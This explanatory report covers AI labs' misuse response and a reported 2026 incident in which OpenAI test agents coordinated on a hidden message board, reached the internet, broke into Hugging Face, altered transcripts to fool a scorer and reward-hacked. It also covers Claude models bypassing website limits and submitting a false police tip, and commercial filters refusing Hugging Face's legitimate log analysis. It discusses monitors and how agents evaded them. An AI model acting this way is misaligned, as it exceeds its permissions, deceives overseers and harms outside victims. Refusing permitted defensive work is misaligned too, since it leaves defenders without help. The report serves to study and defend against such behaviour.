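The decision can be written as a comparison of two harms. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, B the harm that a referral would prevent if it is, and C the harm that a police visit does to an innocent user. A referral is worthwhile when

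p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If B is 200 times C, reviewers should refer any case with more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. If the police manage to prevent only one in ten of the attacks reported to them, B falls to 20 times C, and the threshold rises to about 5%. The numbers are invented, but "credible and imminent" sounds like a much higher bar than either. A low bar has its own problem, which is that nearly everyone the police visit will be innocent.

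OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria some months before the shooting. Under the current criteria, a user does not have to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

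On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in an update on violence prevention that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) objects that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year allows a rough comparison. If OpenAI counted referrals the same way both times, the annual rate has risen by a factor of about 27 or more.

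OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news coverage of two cases. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission matters because a threat may read differently when the model played along, as it did with the teenager in Texas.

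Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The law requires these reports, and reviewers do not have to predict what the user will do. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union allowed the company to report violent threats to the authorities but did not require it to.

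A threshold for individual violence does not work for a state weapons programme. The local police answer to the government that runs the programme, so a referral to them would prevent almost nothing (B is close to zero) and might warn the programme's researchers. The imminence test also fails, since a programme can run for years without a target or a date. Intelligence agencies, diplomats and export-control officials are more useful recipients because they can act on a pattern long before anyone commits a crime.

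RAND (2026) makes a similar distinction in announcing a report on defences against AI-enabled biological attacks. Cutting off materials and information may stop a person with few resources, while a state is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. Someone working alone on a biological weapon falls between these two cases. The police can stop that person, but work on the weapon may take a year, and a reviewer who waits for signs of an imminent attack will probably call the police too late. Evidence that the person is obtaining materials would be a better reason to call.

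### Warning other labs and governments

A banned user can move to a competitor, so other developers are often the first to need a warning. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data as examples of such weaknesses. A year later, its *Progress Update* confirmed that the exchange includes information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on advanced cyber threats.

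The same body also handles the copying of the companies' models, a commercial problem that gives even fierce competitors an obvious reason to cooperate. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced they would use it to share information about Chinese copying efforts, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Using the channel every week against copying may also make it work better for urgent warnings about weapons, provided those warnings do not get lost among reports of thousands of fake accounts.

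RAND argues for combining signals that look harmless separately but form a clear warning together. As an invented example, suppose one in 100,000 customers is trying to build a biological weapon. Two AI labs and a DNA supplier each notice something about the same customer that is 20 times as common among weapon builders as among everyone else. Each signal alone would raise the chance that this customer is trying to build a weapon to about 0.02%, too low to justify action. If the three signals are independent, together they are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as common among weapon builders, and the chance rises to about 7%.

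The true figure is much lower if one innocent explanation, such as vaccine research, accounts for all three signals. The organisations would also have to exchange information about many people whom none of them has good reason to suspect, and agree on how to match records that belong to the same customer. RAND says the necessary infrastructure is beyond any single company, agency or country, and that some of its nine proposed measures will take years to build.

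Publishing a case reaches defenders whom nobody thought to contact, but it also reaches the offender. Anthropic dealt with this in the dating-app case by dividing the evidence. It published the domains and servers it believed the operators controlled. It gave Apple and Google the details of how the apps had got through their review, and told other AI labs what their models had been used for.

Incident reporting serves a different purpose from information sharing. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that governments that confuse the two may end up with rules too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. The Forum's members have an interest in where the line is drawn, since such rules would bind them, but the distinction is sound. A competitor under attack needs technical details within hours, even if they are uncertain, while a regulator needs a confirmed account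 and the power to ask questions.

California and New York have both passed laws requiring such reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law replaces voluntary sharing of misuse cases. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events in which someone has been harmed, so a developer that blocks a dangerous biology request and bans the user would normally have nothing to report.

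### Turning cases into new safeguards

An investigation can improve protection against future attackers. After the earlier copying campaigns, Anthropic strengthened the classifiers that detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities. Claude also now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the summary is less useful for training another model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic restricted how new accounts can alter earlier parts of a conversation, because attackers had used such changes to obtain the reasoning.

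Attackers also run experiments. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A safeguard that stops 99% of techniques would still have let about 120 through.

There is some evidence that stronger safeguards change what attackers do. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This evidence is unusually direct because the judgement came from the people the safeguards were meant to stop. Fable's safeguards also moved part of the problem to a competitor and to Anthropic's own older model.

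Cases can change how a developer trains and tests its models as well. OpenAI has made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs that build up over a long conversation. O'Leary also promised regular reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. Anthropic's distillation experiments followed from a threat. Investigators had found out what the copiers were taking, and the experiments examined what a copier could gain from it.

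OpenAI's October update went further. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them. It will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Users the system estimates to be under 18 will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

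These rules will affect many more people than those involved in the cases that prompted them. A teenager writing a school essay about gun laws may get a worse answer, and so may an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing the error rate of its age estimates or the number of chats it ends. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new limits do more harm than they prevent.

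### Trusted access and blocked defenders

Overblocking can also weaken defences. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, discovered that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct the attack.

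Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies the developer of GLM-5.2 as Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses outside China. An American company under attack therefore relied on a model from a developer that Anthropic accuses of copying American models.

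Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or say how many requests they refused, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. The cause is fairly clear, though. The filters assessed the content of the requests and could not identify who was sending them. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem but said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, and the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice. Running the model on the defender's own machines also avoids sending stolen passwords in the logs to an outside company. But a hospital or a town council probably lacks the AI engineers and hardware that Hugging Face has for running large models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls the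 incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

OpenAI responded after the attack by bringing Hugging Face into a trusted access programme that let it use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A security team in the middle of an incident cannot wait for someone to check its documents, so the programme will mainly help teams that join before they need it.

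OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* names US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the organisations involved in its cyber programme. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to American and British government institutes so they could test its abilities and safeguards. It plans to tighten the programme's safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November 2026.

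OpenAI asks for more paperwork in biology. Under its *Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. Their research must fit their institution's mission, and they must be willing to supply further documents for as long as they have access. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme, open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. The company considers these institutions' biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI also offers a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected American government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

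These conditions favour large, established institutions. A small company or a university in a poorer country may do equally careful work but have much less evidence of it to put on a form. A column in the Miami Herald points out that OpenAI has not published its vetting standards or a full list of approved partners. Applicants know what to submit, but a rejected laboratory cannot check whether OpenAI treated it like other applicants. One scheme requires a service agreement, so OpenAI is also choosing among its own customers.

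Vetting establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key to an account with fewer filters would be worth more to a thief, so developers have to monitor trusted accounts at least as closely as ordinary ones.

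## Investigating harmful actions by the lab's own models

In almost every case so far, a person was responsible, and investigators had to find out who. A developer's logs can also contain an attack that nobody ordered. AI agents run commands and use websites during training and testing, and one that steals a password or breaks into a server leaves much the same records as a human hacker. Developers now examine those records with methods they first used against abusive customers, including automatic alerts, log reviews and reconstructed timelines.

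Misuse and misalignment are easier to separate in theory than during an incident, when staff may see only a strange login or an overloaded server and have to respond before they know the cause. OpenAI's staff faced this situation several times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Three warnings before the intrusion

The incident began on 12 May, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs could not find a file it needed for its task. It left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking for the file. Other agents could read the note, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. OpenAI's staff "accidentally forgot" to upload a file for one assignment, according to Eastland in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*.

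Other agents found the notes and replied, and the server became a message board. The table follows the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message | Nothing |
| 26 May | Used the package server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
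| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff investigated an alert, found the message board and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders opened a security incident and rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 9–13 July | Attacked outside services and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
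| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the agents |
| 20 July | – | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the intrusion. The 5 July responders found that somebody had administrator access, so they took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the route and reported the flaw to the software's maker, which would have been a sensible response to a human intruder.

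But the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two groups of staff had already seen it. OpenAI has not explained why they did not pass on what they knew, and says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. It also does not say which department the May team belonged to, so we cannot assume that the cause was a gap between security and alignment staff. The 27 June alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and the on-call responders understood what they were looking at. In that case, the information seems to have been lost among people who did similar work.

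A responder who saw only a compromised server had reason to think that rebuilding it had ended the problem, but someone who knew about the model's training would have expected the agents to try again. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not change the model. The model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

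In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May (The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). Tom Hegel, a threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Analysts also attribute attacks to hacking groups by matching activity to known behaviour. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described.

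### Tracing the attack and explaining it

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's security staff discovered that their own agents were responsible.

The investigation used ordinary methods. Staff traced the 19 July alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents had been storing stolen material in an account at an outside company. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Commercial models had largely refused to help Hugging Face analyze its logs, but it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. The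 evidence is strong because the two companies identified the same infrastructure from different records.

These traces identified the agents and the victim but did not show why a model taking a test had attacked another company. To find out, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing, including the models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Reward hacking had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

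The test itself added to the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The difference is even larger when one allows for the size of the two groups:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, but agents without a legitimate solution had an obvious reason to look for an illegitimate one. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent.

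The nonprofit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' motives more closely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that proves a task is solved, but they kept going because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the code, so the attack could not have improved their results.

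OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for the answers. The two explanations call for different remedies. Keeping answers off the internet would help prevent a model from copying them, but it would do little to stop a model that already has the answer from hiding how it got it.

METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, a problem Anthropic's investigators also faced with GTG-1002. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, METR found places where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another, though all the examples it saw were small. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach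 its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

### Would the safeguards for customers have stopped it?

OpenAI had turned off several safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it checked how those safeguards would have performed. The cyber classifiers built to stop human hackers would have flagged the high-risk answers from the test as unsafe. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI tried. Adding the standard instructions and software around OpenAI's public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

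Misuse safeguards unsurprisingly carried over to harmful actions by the lab's own models, since a classifier can detect an attack whether or not a person asked for it. The results are preliminary, though, and come from replaying known events. A model that can take the reviewer into account may act differently from one that has never been exposed to it.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked in July, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, an alert reached the right people and they identified the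 cause, but the test continued.

### Who can stop a test

OpenAI is addressing that failure by adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing safety incident plan. The protocol will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also list the teams that must take part and specify who may stop a test, contact affected companies or approve a restart. OpenAI's stated reason is that this behaviour does not fit neatly into either a safety or a security category, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

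Alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors now go to security and research staff, and the most severe ones page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, they would probably have had to pause the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

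A rule this strict would be hard to apply to customers. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a batch had 30,000 and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one run in 10,000, staff would handle about three false alarms per batch. Each wrong pause would waste computing time and annoy a researcher, but nobody would lose access to a service they depend on. A developer can therefore accept many more false alarms about its own agents than about users, as long as the staff who answer them don't start to assume that every alert is false.

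The new process depends on research managers accepting the delays. OpenAI says it put its largest planned training run on hold after the incident, at significant cost. Managers will find it harder to accept a delay when an alert looks minor and a release is close.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cyber tests. It stopped all such tests the same day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. The earliest incidents, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts and found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts, far rarer than the dangerous exchanges on the hypothetical service described earlier.

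In these cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic considered this only a partial excuse. It concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A security team could have closed the case once it found the configuration error, but judging whether Claude should have realized the systems were real required people who study how models reason.

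On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported further incidents, this time on ordinary websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages. On 18 July, it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

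Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip its AI model had submitted. It found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The delay is easier to understand because Claude had only filled in a public form with a short, polite message. A monitor looking for hacking would have had no reason to flag that, much as no classifier was likely to flag the Moscow buyer's requests for quotes. The instructions also had a gap. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Trust-and-safety policy writers spend much of their time looking for gaps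 like this before users find them. Somebody with that experience might have asked what would happen if a random page turned out to be a police tip line.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several other cases. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser to reach data that normally costs money. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. OpenAI had blamed the same trait for much of what happened in July.

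Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing Claude's training. The White House said AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### Is a misaligned model like a malicious user?

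The comparison works well for collecting evidence and limiting damage. Stolen credentials point to a victim whether a person or a model stole them. A group of agents sharing a message board resembles a network of linked accounts, and one agent's transcript would have revealed as little about the group as one account reveals about its network. The first steps of the response are also the same: saving the records, revoking the credentials, closing the route and warning the victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Classifiers for biology questions work in much the same way.

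OpenAI's agents often wrote down their motives, whereas people who plan a crime usually hide theirs. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and added that the goal was still to find the solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted permission to go ahead, which no human had given. Others read the same board and refused to join because they considered the attack unethical. Such records are useful to investigators but may be incomplete, since a model does not have to write down everything that affects its behaviour.

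The agents' actions also help to show their goals. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent had run every destructive cloud command as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This fits an agent seeking information better than one trying to cause damage. That distinction might affect the charge against a human suspect, but with a model, researchers would mainly use it to decide which part of the training to examine.

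Deterrence works poorly on a model. A person may decide not to attack for fear of losing an account or going to prison. OpenAI's agents believed the scorer would disqualify cheats, but instead of stopping, many looked for ways to alter their transcripts and trick the scorer. They also warned newcomers not to look at the answer so that their records would stay clean. Legal penalties can apply only to the developer. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

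A developer can ban its own model far more effectively than it can ban a person. OpenAI shut down the main model and locked away its weights. Unless someone has copied those weights, the model cannot come back under another name. But a related model can take the same harmful actions. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to examine how it trained a whole family of models, which it also needed for future products.

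The largest difference from investigating a human hacker is that the developer can retrain the model. It can also put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible with a person, and measure whether a remedy works, as OpenAI did when it compared behaviour with and without its usual instructions. Alignment researchers are therefore essential after such an incident, because closing the route prevents one attack, while changing the training may prevent many. But if researchers penalise a model during retraining whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and investigators would lose their best evidence.

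When a model acts on its own during a test, rather than being misused by a customer, the developer is investigating itself, because it chose the training, wrote the task and turned off the safeguards. Outside investigators can help with this, but OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could redact non-public information. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside METR's scope, so it did not examine why the warning from May went no further.

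## Testing whether the work brings the two groups together

Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers now contribute to the same classifiers and safety policies, and sometimes to the same incident response. This shared work may be bringing the two groups together. Alternatively, trust-and-safety staff may be doing their old job under a more prestigious name while the researchers work separately. Company announcements are poor evidence of which is happening, because a company would describe either situation as close collaboration.

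### The argument that only the name is new

Much of the daily work would be familiar to anyone who moderated a social network ten years ago. In July 2026, Anthropic advertised for an analyst to manage queues of suspected child-abuse material, train its reviewers, check their accuracy and write decision trees for them. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) requires experience in trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement. The department is called "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

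Anthropic seems to have renamed its threat investigator job without changing the work. An earlier advertisement, *Threat Investigator, Trust & Safety*, opens with the same description of the role as *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards*. In both, the investigator studies hostile users, looks for vulnerabilities and develops new ways to detect abuse.

Machine learning does not make the work new either. Email providers have for decades used spam classifiers trained on decisions by users and reviewers. Investigators still connect accounts mainly through familiar clues such as shared servers.

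OpenAI went further and dropped the old name. After Dave Willner stepped down as its head of trust and safety in July 2023, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess their dangers, and Superalignment would work on AI more capable than people. Somebody still had to review and close suspicious ChatGPT accounts after the division was gone.

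Renaming the work can also change who gets the budget. Alice, a company that sells safety services to AI developers and online platforms, describes a trust-and-safety manager who set money aside for generative AI in early 2023, then found that her employer had given the responsibility to a new responsible-AI department. The company says it has since seen this happen to many trust-and-safety leaders at major technology companies. It also says that some AI safety teams treated a written policy as an afterthought, although writing policies is among the things trust-and-safety staff do best.

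Alice names no companies and has many customers in trust and safety, so its stories cannot show how common the problem is. In one story, Alice also puts part of the blame on the trust-and-safety team. The team bought services it could not judge because it did not understand generative AI. It refused to let its AI safety colleagues talk to the suppliers because it feared losing its role, but it lost the project anyway.

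If the relabelling argument is right, a developer that wants better monitoring should hire experienced moderators and investigators and give them authority, because they already know how to do most of the job.

### The argument that the work is new

A social network moderates what its users write, while an AI developer also has to deal with what its own product writes and can change that product. This has led to work with no close equivalent at a social network.

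To train a probe, for example, somebody has to know how to read a model's internal activations, and somebody has to decide which chemistry questions the probe should flag. A policy writer working alone could describe what to detect but would have no way to find it in the activations, and a researcher without that description could build an accurate detector for the wrong thing.

Capability thresholds also need both kinds of knowledge, because policy staff have to turn the evaluators' measurements into rules. Platforms never had to measure how much their features would help a novice build a weapon. Investigations of a lab's own models may depend on shared knowledge even more. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt a compromised server without knowing about the agents' message board, they did not fix the behaviour that had caused the problem.

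These examples answer the relabelling argument well, because the judgements behind queues and bans can change even when the queues and bans look the same. However, one group can need the other's output without working with it. Policy staff could send researchers a rule and get a classifier back without either group learning how the other thinks.

Alice describes a similar split between "model people", who concentrate on making a model safe before launch, and "system people", who watch how users behave afterwards. If the first group just hands over to the second at launch, the product may become safer without bringing the two groups any closer together.

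### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists six things that should look different depending on whether the two groups are integrating, one of them has only changed its name, or a new specialism is forming between them while most members of the original groups stay apart.

| What to check | Integration | Relabelling | New specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Each group adopts some of the other's methods | Each group keeps its own | A small team combines both |
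| Data and authorship | Case data reaches researchers, and enforcement staff share the credit | Researchers publish without enforcement staff | The same few people appear on most joint work |
| Careers | People move in both directions | People get new titles for similar jobs | Recruits come from both groups and stay in between |
| Pay and rank | Similar at similar seniority | Enforcement staff remain well behind | The specialists earn as much as researchers, and other enforcement staff do not |
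| Delaying a launch | Either group can do it on the strength of its own findings | Enforcement staff can only advise | The specialists can do it within their subject |
| Fraud, child abuse and other everyday harms | They keep their staff and gain new tools | They continue much as before | They fall behind as talent and money go to catastrophic misuse |

Some results would fit more than one explanation. A pay gap, for instance, may reflect what other companies offer machine-learning engineers rather than a difference in respect. Results also depend on which people one studies, because a lab can integrate ten specialists but not hundreds of their colleagues.

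### Methods, data and authorship

Each group has taken up methods from the other. Anthropic's researchers train classifiers from a written list that resembles a moderation policy. Safeguards staff at Anthropic also work with the teams that train Claude. When testing or detection turns up a harmful kind of answer, they can together change the reward models, which score Claude's answers during training. Moderators at a social network could remove a harmful post but had no comparable way to change its author. With advice from ThroughLine, an organisation that supports people in crisis, the safeguards and training teams also worked on how Claude should respond to users at risk of self-harm without refusing to talk to them.

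Investigators have also taken up research methods. In Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, they tried to measure uplift, a concept from the testing of dangerous capabilities. The Threat Intelligence team also attacks Anthropic's safeguards to find new ways round them, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*, a profile of the team's head. The evidence on methods favours integration over relabelling, but only moderately, because researchers might have arrived at a list of permitted content without asking a policy writer, and investigators might have adopted the concept of uplift without talking to researchers.

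Authorship is better evidence of who worked with whom. In 2025, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team that would study jailbreak resistance, automated attacks on models, and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". This is the clearest case of a lab giving one team both problems. The team's ten founding members included its leader, Mrinank Sharma, and Meg Tong, who were the first two authors on the original classifier paper. They also included Jerry Wei, the second author on the later classifier paper, and Ted Sumers, who led the research on summarising accounts.

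The team is separate from Anthropic's broader Safeguards organisation, which maintains the rules for users and builds the systems that apply them. Anthropic expected the team to benefit from working closely with that organisation, because the team would learn quickly whether its defences worked and could help define the threats. But Anthropic announced the team on its Alignment Science blog, and the team sought research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills. It also planned to run some projects through MATS, which trains people for AI safety research, so none of these routes would bring in a fraud investigator.

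The project on summarising accounts was closer to an equal collaboration, since enforcement staff designed part of the method and shared the credit. The most prominent authors of the classifier research came from the research side. Enforcement staff may still have contributed a great deal, since a place in a long author list or an acknowledgement doesn't show how much work someone did. Klein is also credited on the study of 832 banned accounts, so investigators can publish quantitative research of their own.

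Data passes between the groups. The analyst described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) reports detection errors to engineers and data scientists, so that the detectors miss less and raise fewer false alarms, and tells policy staff about gaps that real cases expose. Both tasks are useful, but reviewers at social networks did them too. Better evidence of integration would be reviewers helping to decide what the next study should examine, as they seem to have done in the summarisation project.

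### Careers across the line

Klein worked on threat intelligence and countering violent extremism at Google, then built the trust-and-safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, before joining Anthropic. His career shows that AI developers value trust-and-safety experience enough to put it in charge of their most publicised investigations. But he does roughly the same work at Anthropic as he did elsewhere, with a new kind of product and more serious threats, so his career is at least as consistent with relabelling trust-and-safety work as with integrating the two groups.

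Andrea Vallone's move looks more like a crossing between the two groups. She founded a research team called Model Policy at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year at OpenAI, she led research on how a model should respond to users who show emotional dependence or signs of mental distress. Trust-and-safety staff have dealt with self-harm for years, so her move brought a subject they know well to an alignment team.

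However, Vallone was a researcher both before and after the move. Techyes' report on the move mentions her work on rule-based rewards, a training method in which written rules help to score a model's answers. The method resembles policy writing because someone has to define a good refusal, but using it takes machine-learning skills. Her career is clearer evidence that the subject moved between trust-and-safety and alignment teams than that someone from enforcement did.

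Johannes Heidecke's job at OpenAI combined the two problems described above. He joined as an AI safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024, responsible for alignment work and tests of dangerous capabilities. Three careers are too few to show a trend, and people with prominent jobs are not typical. A reviewer who became an alignment researcher, or an alignment researcher who took over an investigations team, would be stronger evidence.

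Job requirements show how hard such a move would be. For the child-safety job, Anthropic requires experience of reviewing content and treats Python as a bonus. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) requires Python and at least four years in machine-learning or research work, but no experience of investigating abuse. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* asks for some familiarity with technical AI safety research, and candidates interview in Python. A good reviewer would therefore need several years of retraining, while an engineer could start work on misuse without any enforcement experience.

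### Pay and rank

Anthropic first advertised the two enforcement jobs on 10 July 2026 and the Safeguards engineering job on 9 October 2025. It updated all three advertisements on 21 August 2026, so the salary ranges applied at the same time.

| Job | Department | Annual salary | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
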